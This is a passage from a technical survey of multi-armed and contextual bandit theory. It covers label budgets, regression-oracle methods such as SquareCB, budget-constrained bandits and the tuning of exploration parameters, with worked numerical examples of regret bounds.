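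Lee and Kosorok's learner compares N candidate policies, and is more likely to buy an outcome in two situations. One is when the policies still in contention disagree about what to do, because the outcome can then help to choose between them. The other is when the surrogate leaves much uncertainty about the outcome. To avoid bias from this selective buying, the learner replaces the outcome Y with

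$$\Phi=h+\frac{Q}{\rho}(Y-h),$$

where h is its prediction from the surrogate, ρ is the probability of buying, and Q is 1 if it buys and 0 otherwise. Suppose the prediction is 0.6, the true outcome is 0.8 and the probability of buying is 0.2. Then Φ is 1.6 in a fifth of cases and 0.6 in the rest, which averages to 0.8. The average is correct however poor the prediction is, but Φ varies more when ρ is small. If the learner buys in a share B/T of the rounds, the correction has a variance of order T/B and a standard deviation of order √(T/B).

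The resulting regret against the best of the N policies is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

$$\sqrt{KT\ln N}\,\Big(1+\sqrt{\frac TB}\Big).$$

The table shows this for T = 10,000, two actions and 1,024 policies, which is the number of ways to assign one of the two actions to each of ten contexts.

| Labels B | Factor 1 + √(T/B) | Bound without constants or extra logarithms | Per round |
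|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 745 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 1,550 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 11 | 4,096 | 0.41 |

When every outcome is observed, the bound is the sum of two equal terms, so it is twice either one. Observing only a tenth of the outcomes roughly doubles the bound, and observing a hundredth makes it five and a half times as large. With 100 observed outcomes, the bound on the loss per round stays above 0.37 however long the horizon is. Lowering that minimum to 0.05 takes about 5,500 observed outcomes.

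The omitted logarithms make a large difference at this horizon. If we restore the logarithms that appear in the proof, set the unspecified constants to 1 and require 95 percent confidence, the bound is about 3,400 with all 10,000 labels. With 1,000 labels it is more than 12,000, which exceeds the largest possible loss, and with 100 labels it is even higher.

Lee and Kosorok also prove a lower bound of order

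$$\min\Big\{T,\ \sqrt{\frac{KT\ln N}{\ln K}}\sqrt{\frac TB}\Big\},$$

so the factor √(T/B) is unavoidable in the worst case. Their own learner buys exactly B outcomes in every run, but the lower bound requires only that a learner buy at most B on average. A learner that buys 200 outcomes in half of all runs and none in the others would satisfy this weaker condition for B = 100, and even this freedom does not improve the rate. The upper and lower bounds match only in their growth rates. For the example with 100 labels, the constants in the proof give a lower bound of about 35.

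The surrogate in that proof is the same in every round, so it carries no information. An informative surrogate can greatly reduce regret, even if it doesn't show which action is better. In another of Lee and Kosorok's examples, the primary outcome is ½ whatever the learner does, except in rare rounds when it is 1 for the better of two actions and 0 for the worse. The surrogate identifies these rounds. A learner that sees the surrogate before deciding whether to use a label needs to observe the outcome of only one such round, and its expected regret is at most ½. A learner that must decide before seeing the surrogate may use all its labels on uninformative rounds. When the informative rounds have probability 1/(2B), this learner's worst-case expected regret is at least T/(8B), which is 125 for B = 10 labels and T = 10,000 rounds.

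Lee and Kosorok used data from a video app to test how much the surrogate helps. In each round, the learner chose one of five videos and saw the surrogate, which was whether the user watched for more than seven seconds. It could then use part of its budget to observe the share of the video watched. Over 22,417 rounds, using the surrogate to choose which outcomes to observe reduced regret most clearly with budgets of 4 to 8 percent of the rounds. At 2 percent, or 448 labels, it made little difference because the learner had to observe at least the first 346 outcomes to get started. With much larger budgets, the learner saw enough outcomes without careful selection.

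### Adapting a language model with few labels

*Optimal Budgeted Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies a confidence threshold to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on a particular subject. In each round, the learner chooses among several answers to a question, and a label reveals the correct one. The theory assumes that an answer's true score is a weighted sum of d known features. The learner asks for a label if the highest upper confidence limit among the answers exceeds the lowest lower limit by more than c/√(1 + q), where q is the number of labels so far and c is a constant.

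With a label in every round, Wang and colleagues prove regret of order d√T for an optimistic learner, which chooses the answer with the highest upper limit. They say that their algorithm uses a greedy update to save computation, and that this version also appears to have sublinear regret in practice. The theorem does not cover the greedy version, because the proof relies on the argument in step 2 above, which fails for a learner that picks the answer with the highest estimated score. Such a learner can pass over a good answer that it has underrated, and the loss then depends on that answer's interval, which may be wide. Greedy rules can work well, and one might expect them to here, since a label reveals the correct answer whatever the model chose, but the support for this version is only experimental, and a regret bound would need its own proof.

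The theorem for a limited budget has a more serious problem. Its regret bound, of order √(dB) + c√B, falls as the number of labels B falls. With a single noisy label, the bound would hardly grow with T. The error is in the sum over unlabelled rounds. The threshold stays the same until the next label, so many rounds can each lose up to that amount, but the proof counts each value of the threshold only once. With c = 1, 100 labels and 10,000 rounds, the proof bounds the regret from unlabelled rounds by about 20. But if the threshold is 1/√101 in all 9,900 of those rounds, their regret can reach about 985, which again is of order T/√B. The algorithm also narrows its confidence intervals after unlabelled rounds, even though no reward is observed in them.

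The experiments still provide some evidence for the labelling rule. In a simulation with 20,000 rounds and labels in a tenth of them, Wang and colleagues report total regret of about 49, compared with 40 for a learner that saw every label and 457 for one that chose its labels at random. On medical exam questions, a small language model was 55.9 percent accurate with a tenth of the labels and 59.2 percent accurate with all of them. They report no comparison with random labelling for these questions, so the small drop may mean only that the model needed few labels, however they were chosen.

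## How the estimator enters: general-form bounds

The UCB1 proof is specific to one estimator, the average of an arm's past rewards. A learner that sees contexts usually needs a richer one, such as a linear model, a decision tree or a neural network. A general-form bound covers many estimators with a single proof. It applies to any learner whose estimator meets a condition on its errors, and it expresses the regret limit using a symbol for the size of those errors. Replacing the symbol with the error size of a particular estimator gives a numerical bound.

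Work on budgets commonly requires the estimator to supply either an error width for every arm in every context or a single bound on the total squared error of its predictions.

### An error width for every arm

Chzhen and colleagues use an estimator with a width w_t(x, a) for every round t, context x and arm a. The learner can calculate this width from the contexts and arms so far. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated reward and the estimated cost must both lie within this width of their true values, for all contexts, arms and rounds at once.

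The widths give the optimistic estimates in the pricing rule described earlier, under which the learner plays the arm with the highest score. An arm's score, its priced reward on these estimates, is never below its true priced reward. It is too high by at most 2(1 + λ_t) widths, where λ_t is the current price of the budget, since each estimate may already err by one width in the favourable direction before the learner adds another. The arm played has a score at least as high as the best arm's true priced reward. If s_t is again the shortfall in priced reward from choosing the wrong arm in round t, then

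$$\sum_t s_t\ \le\ 2\sum_t(1+\lambda_t)\,w_{t-1}(x_t,a_t).$$

The sum includes only the widths of arms the learner plays, so an arm it never plays can stay uncertain without increasing the sum. Chzhen and colleagues require this sum to be of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and linear and logistic models meet this requirement.

Without contexts or a budget, the sum is easy to work out. After s plays of an arm, the width is √(ln(2KT/δ)/(2s)), as in the earlier high-probability bound. The widths over N plays of one arm then add up to at most √(2N ln(2KT/δ)), and the total over K arms is largest when they share the plays equally. Allowing a loss of 1 for each arm's first play, regret is at most

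$$2\sqrt{2KT\ln(2KT/\delta)}+K,$$

or about 3,500 for ten arms, 10,000 rounds and 95 percent confidence.

Cheung and Li (2025), in *Episodic Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks under Conversion Models*, make a similar assumption for a seller who restocks after each selling season. The seller knows what each sale would earn and how much stock it would use, but has to estimate the probability that a customer accepts an offer and the distribution of customers' contexts. The assumption about widths concerns the acceptance probability. Cheung and Li list linear, logistic, Gaussian process and neural network models of this probability for which earlier work constructs suitable confidence intervals.

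For other classes of reward model, widths can be correct and still lead to high regret. Suppose arm A always has an expected reward of 0.5, and there are 999 equally common contexts. The learner considers 1,000 reward models. In the true model, arm B earns 0.25 on average in every context. Each of the other models differs only in one context, where B earns 0.75 on average. Over 10,000 rounds, each context comes up about ten times, but with rewards of 0 or 1, it takes about 18 plays of B in a context to rule out the higher average with enough confidence. An optimistic learner therefore plays B in nearly every round and loses about 2,500 in expected reward. Always playing A would lose nothing, or about 2.5 if one of the other models were true.

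### Total squared error and the inverse-gap rule

Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, point out that without strong assumptions about the class, the regret of optimistic methods can be proportional to the number of functions in it. Their own algorithm, SquareCB, does without widths. It uses an online regression oracle, which is any procedure that predicts the reward of each arm in the current context, observes the reward of the arm played, and updates itself. Write r̂_t(x, a) for the prediction and r(x, a) for the true expected reward. The condition is that, whatever contexts and arms come up,

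$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat r_t(x_t,a_t)-r(x_t,a_t)\big)^2\ \le\ \text{Reg}_{sq}(T).$$

The name Reg_sq comes from the usual way of proving such a limit, which starts by bounding the oracle's regret in squared prediction error. This regret is the oracle's total squared error in predicting the noisy rewards minus that of the best function in a class. If the true reward model belongs to that class (realizability), the same bound also holds for the expected value of the sum above.

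This condition leaves the learner with less information than widths do. It knows that its predictions have been good on the whole for the arms it played, but it can't tell which of today's predictions are unreliable. SquareCB therefore picks arms at random, with a rule that Abe and Long introduced for linear models in 1999. Let b be the arm with the highest prediction. Every other arm gets the probability

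$$p_a=\frac{1}{K+\gamma(\hat r_b-\hat r_a)},$$

and b gets the rest. With ten arms and γ = 100, an arm that looks 0.1 worse than b gets 5 percent of the plays, and one that looks 0.5 worse gets 1.7 percent. The exploration parameter γ sets how fast the probability falls. As *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes, the choice becomes uniform as γ approaches zero and greedy as it grows without limit.

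### From one round to a regret bound

The proof of SquareCB's bound rests on an inequality for a single round. It holds for any predictions and any true rewards. With a* for the arm that is really best,

$$\sum_a p_a(r_{a^*}-r_a)\ \le\ \frac{2K}{\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{4}\sum_a p_a(\hat r_a-r_a)^2 .$$

The left side is the expected loss in the round, and the last sum is the expected squared error at the arm the learner plays. The proof repeatedly uses the inequality e ≤ 1/(γq) + (γ/4)qe², which holds for any error e and any positive q.

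1. Split the loss from playing arm a into three parts: r̂_b − r̂_a, the loss that the predictions imply; r̂_a − r_a, the amount by which the learner overrated a; and r_{a*} − r̂_b, the amount by which the best arm beats the highest prediction.
2. An arm that looks u worse than b adds u/(K + γu) to the first part, which is less than 1/γ. The K − 1 arms other than b add at most (K − 1)/γ.
3. For the second part, take q = 1. Overrating costs at most 1/γ plus γ/4 times the expected squared error.
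4. For the third part, suppose the best arm looks u worse than b, and its true reward is e above its prediction. The third part is then e − u. The learner plays this arm with probability p = 1/(K + γu), or at least 1/K if the arm is b itself. Taking q = p gives e ≤ K/γ + u + (γ/4)pe², and the u cancels.
5. The constants add up to 2K/γ. The best arm's squared error counts only once, because its prediction can't be both too high and too low.

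The cancellation in step 4 explains the form of the rule. The worse an arm looks, the less often the learner plays it, so a large error in its estimated reward can go unnoticed for longer. But an arm that looks much worse can be the best one only if the error is large, and a large error adds a lot to the squared error even if the learner rarely plays the arm.

Adding up the rounds gives a bound on expected regret:

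$$\text{Regret}(T)\ \le\ \frac{2KT}{\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{4}\,\text{Reg}_{sq}(T).$$

The first term falls as γ rises and the second grows. They are equal at γ = √(8KT/Reg_sq), where their sum is smallest:

$$\text{Regret}(T)\ \le\ \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{KT\cdot\text{Reg}_{sq}(T)}.$$

Foster and Rakhlin's main theorem is a high-probability version of this bound. With a slightly different γ, regret is at most 4√(KT·Reg_sq) + 8√(KT ln(2/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ.

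No rule that works with every estimator can avoid the factor √K. If a learner knows that one of K coins is better than the rest, and by how much, only K reward models are possible, so Reg_sq can be about ln K. By the minimax lower bound, regret must still grow like √(KT).

The number of arms can drop out of the regret bound when the problem has more structure. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) treats the constant in the per-round inequality as a measure of how hard it is to explore. For K unrelated arms, the constant is of order K/γ. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) gives order d/γ if, within each context, an arm's reward is a weighted sum of d features. A learner that uses a suitable exploration rule then has a regret bound of order √(dT·Reg_sq).

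### Three classes of reward model

Reg_sq is smallest for a finite class. Vovk's aggregating algorithm starts with equal weights on the N functions, reduces the weight of those that predict badly, and combines their predictions according to weight. Whenever the combination does worse than the true function, the true function's share of the weight rises. That share starts at 1/N and can't exceed 1, so the total excess error is at most of order ln N. Foster and Rakhlin give Reg_sq as ln N in their discussion of the theorem and as 2 ln N in the lemma behind it. The figures below use ln N. Using 2 ln N would raise the regret bound by about 40 percent.

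For a linear model with d features, the bound on the total squared error over T rounds is d ln(T/d). After t observations, a fitted model with d weights typically has a squared error of about d/t, and summing this over the rounds gives roughly d ln T.

A nonparametric class assumes no formula, only that the reward changes smoothly with the context. One can approximate such a class by a finite list of functions, so that every function in the class is within ε of one on the list. For functions of p variables that can't change too abruptly, the logarithm of the list's length grows like ε^(−p). The total squared error is then about

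$$\varepsilon^{-p}+T\varepsilon^2,$$

where the first term is the cost of finding the right function on the list and the second comes from the approximation. The best ε is about T^(−1/(2+p)), which makes Reg_sq about T^(p/(2+p)) and regret about √K·T^((1+p)/(2+p)).

The table shows the results for ten arms and 10,000 rounds. The last row leaves out the constants in Reg_sq.

| Class | Reg_sq | √(KT·Reg_sq) | Four times this |
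|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 functions | 6.9 | 831 | 3,325 |
| Linear model, 20 features | 124 | 3,526 | 14,102 |
| Smooth functions of two variables | 100 | 3,162 | 12,649 |

For the linear model, the first term of the published bound already exceeds 10,000, the most any learner can lose, so the bound is vacuous. The second term adds 4,859 at 95 percent confidence, and the full bound falls below T only when T exceeds about 42,000. For the finite class, the full bound is 8,183, or 0.82 per round.

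Much of this excess comes from simplifying the formula. Just before the last simplification, Foster and Rakhlin's proof bounds the linear model's regret by about 9,600. The bound on expected regret, which has a constant of √2, is 1,175 for the finite class and 4,986 for the linear model, which is still half of the largest possible reward.

Different estimators for the same class can have quite different values of Reg_sq. Online gradient descent, which adjusts the weights of a linear model a little after each observation, has Reg_sq of order √T however many features there are. If we ignore its constant, that is 100 at 10,000 rounds, compared with 124 for the more careful method in the table. At a million rounds it is 1,000, compared with 216. Gradient descent's regret bound therefore grows faster, as T^(3/4) instead of √T, but it may be smaller over a short horizon or with many features. Gradient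 descent is also faster to run.

For each p, Foster and Rakhlin construct a class of that complexity on which every learner has regret of order at least T^((1+p)/(2+p)), up to logarithmic factors. SquareCB with a suitable oracle matches this lower bound. For p = 2, which also describes neural networks with suitably bounded weights, the rate is T^(3/4).

### Adding a cost estimator

With a budget, the learner has to predict costs too. Han, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks under Realizability via Regression Oracles*, give SquareCB a second oracle for this purpose and call the result SquareCBwK. In each round the learner computes a score for every arm,

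$$\hat r_t(x_t,a)+\lambda_t\Big(\frac BT-\hat c_t(x_t,a)\Big),$$

and applies the inverse-gap rule to the scores. It then raises or lowers the price λ_t according to what it spent. The per-round inequality needs no change, because it holds for any predictions, and it now limits the shortfall s_t in priced reward.

An error in the predicted cost changes the score by λ_t times as much, and the algorithm allows prices up to T/B. Slivkins and colleagues, who independently combined SquareCB with budget prices, show how the two kinds of error add up. Since (x + y)² ≤ 2x² + 2y², the total squared error of the scores for one resource is at most

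$$2\,\text{Reg}^{\,r}_{sq}+2\Big(\frac TB\Big)^2\text{Reg}^{\,c}_{sq},$$

where the superscripts stand for the reward and cost oracles. Substituting this for Reg_sq gives the main terms of Han and colleagues' bound, which is of order

$$\sqrt{KT\cdot\text{Reg}^{\,r}_{sq}}+\Big(\frac TB+1\Big)\sqrt{KT\cdot\text{Reg}^{\,c}_{sq}}$$

when the budget is proportional to T, apart from a logarithmic term. (The bound that Slivkins and colleagues print omits the factor √K, which makes it about three times too small for ten arms.)

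Suppose the budget is a quarter of the horizon, and the learner has 1,000 candidate functions each for rewards and costs. With ten arms and 10,000 rounds, the first term is 831 and the second is five times as large. Their sum is nearly 5,000 before any constants, which is more than the 4,667 that the informed policy earns in the running example with the same horizon and budget. The multiplier is high because it allows for the highest possible shadow price, 4, whereas the shadow price in that example is 0.44.

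In some applications, one estimator can predict both reward and cost. When a shop sells an item at price q, it earns q and uses one unit of stock, so the only unknown is the probability of a sale. Slivkins and colleagues suggest predicting this probability directly. An error of e in this estimate changes the score by |q − λ|e, because the errors in reward and cost partly cancel. If q is 0.5 and λ is 0.44, overestimating the probability of a sale by 0.1 raises the score by only 0.006.

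For linear models with m_r features in the reward model and m_c in the cost model, Han and colleagues report regret of order (m_r + m_c)√T for the earlier width method and √((m_r + m_c)KT) for SquareCBwK with one resource. With 20 features in each model and ten arms, √T is multiplied by 40 for the width method and 20 for SquareCBwK. With a hundred arms, the multipliers are 40 and 63, so the width method has the better bound.

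A good reward model can't make up for a cost model that is hard to learn. To prove this, Han and colleagues consider two arms with identical rewards, so all regret comes from wasting the budget. The arms' costs differ by about α on average, and which arm is cheaper depends on the context. If the class of cost functions is rich enough, every learner picks the more expensive arm in a constant fraction of rounds on some problem in the class. It then wastes budget of order αT, and its reward falls by a similar amount because the budget is scarce. Regret is therefore at least of order αT or the lowest regret possible for the reward class without a budget, whichever is larger.

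For linear costs, α can be about √(m_c/T), so the waste is of order √(m_c T). With 5 reward features, 100 cost features and 10,000 rounds, the rewards contribute about 224 to the lower bound and the costs contribute about 1,000, ignoring constants. Earlier lower bounds for contextual problems with budgets were taken from the problem without a budget, so they would have given only the 224. For linear and nonparametric classes with a single resource, Han and colleagues' upper and lower bounds match in T and in the complexity of the reward and cost classes, up to logarithms, but not in K.

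### When no function in the class is correct

All these bounds assume realizability, meaning that the learner's model class contains the true reward function. Suppose a website models each headline's click rate as a single number, ignoring the visitor's device. Headline A gets clicks from 60 percent of phone users and 40 percent of desktop users, headline B gets clicks from 50 percent of both, and the two groups are equally large. The model's best estimate is 50 percent for each headline. The informed policy shows A on phones and B on desktops, for an average of 55 percent, while a learner with this model gets 50 percent whichever headline it shows. The learner therefore loses 500 clicks over 10,000 visitors and 50,000 over a million. More data makes the estimates more precise but doesn't reduce the loss per visitor.

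Foster and Rakhlin call a class misspecified by ε if some function in it is always within ε of the truth. The total squared error then contains a term of order Tε², like the one in the nonparametric calculation. There the designer could make ε smaller as T grew, but here it is fixed. Putting Reg_sq + 2ε²T in place of Reg_sq makes regret linear. With γ adjusted to ε, their bound on expected regret is

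$$2\sqrt{KT\cdot\text{Reg}_{sq}(T)}+5\varepsilon\sqrt K\,T .$$

With ten arms, 1,000 functions and ε = 0.01, the two terms of the bound are 1,662 and 1,581 at 10,000 rounds. At a million rounds they are about 16,600 and 158,000, so a bias of one percentage point then accounts for about 90% of the bound.

The bound can be far too pessimistic. In the headline example ε is 0.1, and the second term allows a loss of 0.71 per round when the actual loss is 0.05. But some problems do amplify the bias. Foster and Rakhlin cite lower bounds for linear models with many more arms than features, where misspecification adds regret of at least order ε√d per round.

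A biased cost estimate can do less harm if the learner sets its price by what it actually spends. In the running example, if the estimator always estimates arm A's cost as 0.9 instead of 1, Chzhen and colleagues' learner, which adjusts its price using estimated costs, would play A in about 19 percent of the rounds instead of 17, run out of money about 700 rounds early and lose about 250. SquareCBwK adjusts its price using observed costs, so the price would rise until spending matched the allowance, which would restore the best mixture of A and B apart from exploratory plays. With more arms or contexts, though, a biased cost estimate can also change which arms look worth playing, and adjusting the price can't correct that.

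### Why a consistent estimator gives no rate

Calling an estimator consistent means that its errors vanish as the data grow without limit. Here the relevant version is that the average squared error, Reg_sq(T)/T, tends to zero. Since

$$\sqrt{KT\cdot\text{Reg}_{sq}(T)}=T\sqrt{K\cdot\frac{\text{Reg}_{sq}(T)}{T}},$$

SquareCB's average regret then also tends to zero if the designer sets γ to match, but it can do so arbitrarily slowly. For example, an estimator that discards its first million observations is still consistent. If Reg_sq is T/ln T, the bound on average regret is √(K/ln T), up to a constant. For ten arms, this is above 1 at 10,000 rounds and 0.85 at a million, and it reaches 0.05 only when T has 1,738 digits.

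The nonparametric lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this limit, since the exponent (1 + p)/(2 + p) approaches 1 as p grows. With ten variables (p = 10), the exponent is 11/12, so cutting the average regret per round to a tenth takes a trillion times as many rounds. A designer who knows only that the estimator is consistent doesn't know p, so they can't give a regret rate that holds for every problem.

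Another difficulty is that consistency results usually assume independent draws from one distribution, whereas a bandit learner's early predictions determine which arms it plays and so what it observes later. SquareCB's condition has to hold for such self-selected data. *Bypassing the Monster* (2020) notes that computationally efficient methods with this property are known only for particular classes. This led researchers to look for ways to use ordinary offline estimators, which are fitted to a fixed batch of independent examples.

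Offline methods hold the estimate fixed during each stage of play, so that the data from that stage are independent draws, and then refit the estimator for the next stage. Qin and Zhang report that, with a finite set of arms, such methods match the best regret rate while refitting only about ln T times. Unlike SquareCB, these methods need the contexts to be independent draws from one distribution. Their regret bounds also require a rate at which the estimator's error shrinks, which consistency alone does not provide. For N functions, the offline error after n examples is of order ln(N/δ)/n, and this rate enters the regret bound.

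## How the exploration parameter changes the bound

Raising γ in SquareCB's regret bound lowers one term and increases another. Other exploration parameters have the same two opposing effects. A learner that explores more loses reward by trying arms that look inferior, but it makes fewer mistakes about which arm is best. The parameters differ in what the designer must know to set them and in how much a wrong setting increases regret.

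### The length of a trial phase

In the simplest such policy, explore-then-commit, the learner plays each arm m times and then plays the arm with the higher average in all remaining rounds. Take two arms with a gap of Δ and normally distributed rewards of variance 1. The trial phase costs mΔ, because m of its plays go to the worse arm. The difference between the two averages has variance 2/m, so it favours the wrong arm with probability at most e^(−mΔ²/4). That mistake costs at most TΔ, which gives

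$$\text{Regret}(T)\ \le\ m\Delta+T\Delta\,e^{-m\Delta^2/4}.$$

The table shows the two terms for Δ = 0.1 and T = 10,000. The last column is the exact expected regret, which is easy to calculate for normal rewards.

| Plays of each arm, m | Cost of the trial | Cost of a wrong choice (bound) | Bound | Exact regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 779 | 789 | 245 |
| 650 | 65 | 197 | 262 | 96 |
| 1,288 | 129 | 40 | 169 | 133 |
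| 4,000 | 400 | 0.05 | 400 | 400 |

The bound is smallest at m = (4/Δ²) ln(TΔ²/4), or 1,288. The exact regret is smallest at about half that value, because the exponential term is larger than the actual chance of a wrong choice. A designer who minimizes the bound therefore explores too long and has a regret of 133 instead of 96.

The formula for m contains Δ, which the learner doesn't know. Without it, the designer has to choose an m that works for every gap. The cost of a wrong choice is largest at Δ = √(2/m), where the second term is about 0.86T/√m. With smaller gaps mistakes are cheaper, and with larger ones they are rarer. If no gap exceeds 1, the trial costs at most m, so

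$$\text{Regret}(T)\ \le\ m+\frac{0.86\,T}{\sqrt m}.$$

The bound is smallest at m ≈ 0.57T^(2/3), where it equals about 1.7T^(2/3). For 10,000 rounds, this gives 264 plays of each arm and a bound of 792. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, uses m = T^(2/3), which gives the same rate, and says that such algorithms often do well in practice. If the learner knew the gap, its regret would be at most about 2.4√T for any gap, or 243 over 10,000 rounds.

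No fixed m can improve on the T^(2/3) rate. With a gap of 1, the trial adds m to the regret, and with a gap of √(2/m), the learner commits to the wrong arm in 16 percent of runs, which adds regret proportional to T/√m.

A learner can do better by using the observed rewards to choose when to stop exploring. It alternates between the two arms until one average is clearly higher, which happens sooner when the gap is large. This restores logarithmic regret, but separating exploration from commitment still increases regret. For normal rewards of variance 1, the Lai–Robbins constant is 2/Δ, which Lattimore (2018) uses to define asymptotic optimality. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) gives a lower bound of 4/Δ for policies that follow a fixed order of play until they commit, if they meet the Lai–Robbins condition on every pair of arms. The factor of two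 arises because alternating play leaves both averages equally uncertain, whereas a policy like UCB1 plays the better arm so often that almost all the uncertainty is in the other arm's average. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, showed that separate phases are suboptimal even if the learner knows the gap.

### The probability of a random choice

A learner can also explore throughout instead of only at the start, by picking an arm at random with probability ε in every round and otherwise playing the arm with the highest average. If ε is fixed, regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. With two arms, half of the random choices go to the worse one, so the learner loses at least εΔ/2 per round even after it has identified the better arm. For ε = 0.1 and Δ = 0.1, the loss is at least 50 over 10,000 rounds and 5,000 over a million. Explore-then-commit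 with the right m has a bound of about 350 over a million rounds.

The probability therefore has to fall over time, much as Robbins's lists of forced tosses thin out. Suppose it is c/t in round t (or 1 if c/t is larger). The number of random rounds then grows like c ln T, and by round t each of two arms has had roughly (c/2) ln t random plays. By the same calculation as before, the chance that the averages are misleading is then at most about

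$$e^{-(c/2)\ln t\,\cdot\,\Delta^2/4}=t^{-c\Delta^2/8}.$$

If c is above 8/Δ², these chances add up to a constant over all rounds and regret is logarithmic. For Δ = 0.1, c must be above 800, so the learner picks at random for at least the first 800 rounds. With c = 200, the bound on the number of mistakes grows like T^(3/4). The designer therefore needs a lower limit on the gap Δ to choose c.

If no such limit is available, the probability can fall like t^(−1/3). By round t, each arm has had on the order of t^(2/3) random plays. The loss from choosing the wrong arm in the other rounds is of order t^(−1/3) per round, the same order as the loss from random choices. Over T rounds, each loss adds up to order T^(2/3), as with a trial phase of fixed length, but this schedule doesn't require knowing T in advance. Over 10,000 rounds, it makes about 700 random choices.

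### The width of a confidence bonus

A wider bonus raises the logarithmic term in the regret bound, because the learner needs more plays to rule out an inferior arm. It lowers the regret from misleading averages. The earlier high-probability bound for rewards between 0 and 1 shows both effects through δ, the probability that some average is off by more than its width. Those runs cost at most TΔ, so for two arms expected regret is at most

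$$\frac{2}{\Delta}\ln\frac{4T}{\delta}+\Delta+\delta T\Delta .$$

With Δ = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the best δ is 0.02, which gives a bound of 310. If δ is ten times smaller, the bound rises only to 338, and even at δ = 10⁻⁶ it is 488. If δ is ten times too large, the bound is 444, and it keeps rising almost in proportion to δ. Making δ too small increases the bound only logarithmically, so a designer who doesn't know Δ can use δ = 1/T and get a bound of 396.

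Very narrow bonuses can cause high regret. For normal rewards, halving a tuned policy's squared bonus width has the same effect as assuming half the true variance. In Fan and Glynn's earlier example, that assumption makes regret grow at least roughly like √T.

### Setting the γ of inverse-gap sampling

SquareCB's γ has no such asymmetry. Its bound, 2KT/γ + (γ/4)Reg_sq(T), consists of two equal terms at the best γ. If γ is c times the best value, one term is divided by c and the other is multiplied by c, so the bound is

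$$\frac12\Big(c+\frac1c\Big)$$

times its minimum. Setting γ twice too high or too low raises the bound by a quarter. Setting it ten times too high or too low multiplies it by about five. With ten arms, 1,000 candidate functions and 10,000 rounds, the best γ is about 340 and the bound is 1,175. With γ at 34 or 3,400, the bound is about 5,900.

This factor of five is the same at every horizon, but the penalty for a wrong trial length m grows with T because m appears in an exponent. For Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, the best m is about 3,130. A trial ten times too long multiplies the bound by 9, and one ten times too short multiplies it by 130.

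The best γ is √(8KT/Reg_sq), so to calculate it the designer must know the number of arms K, the horizon T and an upper bound on the estimator's total squared error Reg_sq, but not the gaps. Because of the square root, an error of a factor of 100 in T or Reg_sq changes γ by only a factor of ten. The bound on Reg_sq has to come from theory because prediction errors on observed rewards include noise. With 0-or-1 rewards, noise can contribute a total squared error of 2,500 over 10,000 rounds, while Reg_sq for the 1,000 functions is 6.9.

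With a budget, the designer also needs a limit on the error of the cost estimator. Han and colleagues set

$$\gamma=\sqrt{\frac{KT}{\text{Reg}^{\,r}_{sq}+(T/B+1)^2\,\text{Reg}^{\,c}_{sq}+4\ln(2T)}}.$$

With ten arms, 10,000 rounds, 1,000 candidate functions each for rewards and costs, and a budget equal to a quarter of the horizon, γ is about 21. If one arm's score is 0.1 higher than those of the other nine, the learner plays it only 26 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if it played all arms equally. The theorem guarantees low regret only for a learner that still explores heavily at the end of the horizon.

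### When the horizon is unknown

*What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018) notes that a clinical study often has a fixed number of patients, while in other settings the number of decisions, called the horizon, is not known in advance. The doubling trick adapts any policy to an unknown horizon. The learner guesses a horizon, runs the policy with the parameters for that guess, and restarts with a guess twice as long when it reaches the end.

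If regret in a block of length L is at most C√L, each block's bound is 71 percent of the next one's, so the total over T rounds is at most about 3.4C√T. Doubling the block length works less well for logarithmic regret. Bounds of C ln L on successive blocks add up to order (ln T)², which at 10,000 rounds is about seven times C ln T. Squaring the block length each time keeps the total within four times C ln T. However, the last block can then be planned for nearly T² rounds, and a √L bound for that length is of order T.

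Some policies don't need restarts. UCB1's index uses the current round instead of the horizon. SquareCB can let γ grow in proportion to √t. If the bound on Reg_sq doesn't depend on T, summing the per-round inequality then gives a regret bound of 2√(KT·Reg_sq), which is 41 percent above the bound for a known horizon.

Doubling also works for other unknown quantities. In *Truth and Regret in Online Scheduling* (2017), the learner doesn't know the range of the rewards either. It starts with a guess of 1, and whenever it sees a reward outside the guessed range, it doubles the guess and restarts. Running this procedure inside each block of the doubling schedule for T preserves the order of the regret bound.

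The constants can become very large. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025) uses doubling for arms whose rewards rise the more they are pulled. In each block, the learner spends half the time estimating how good the best arm can become and half using that estimate. With two arms and the tuning parameter α set to a typical value of ½, the theorem guarantees less than 1/90,000 of the benchmark's reward.

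With a fixed budget, the best mixture of arms depends on the allowance per round, which depends on the horizon. Doubling can't solve this problem, because restarting with a new guess doesn't recover money already spent. In the running example, arm A earns 0.8 at a cost of 1, arm B earns 0.4 at a cost of 0.1, and the budget is 2,500. A learner that plans for 5,000 rounds plays A in 44 percent of them, earns 2,889 and runs out of money. If the horizon turns out to be 10,000, it earns nothing more, although the best plan would have earned 4,667. A learner that plans for 10,000 rounds but is stopped after 5,000 earns 2,333 instead of 2,889 and has half its money left.

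### Exploration that uses up the budget

Trial plays also lose more reward when the budget is small. Suppose the running example's budget is only 100, so the best plan is to spend it all on B. A trial play of A earns 0.8 but uses money that would have paid for ten plays of B, which together would earn 4. Ten trial plays of A therefore reduce the total reward by 32, or 8 percent of the 400 available.

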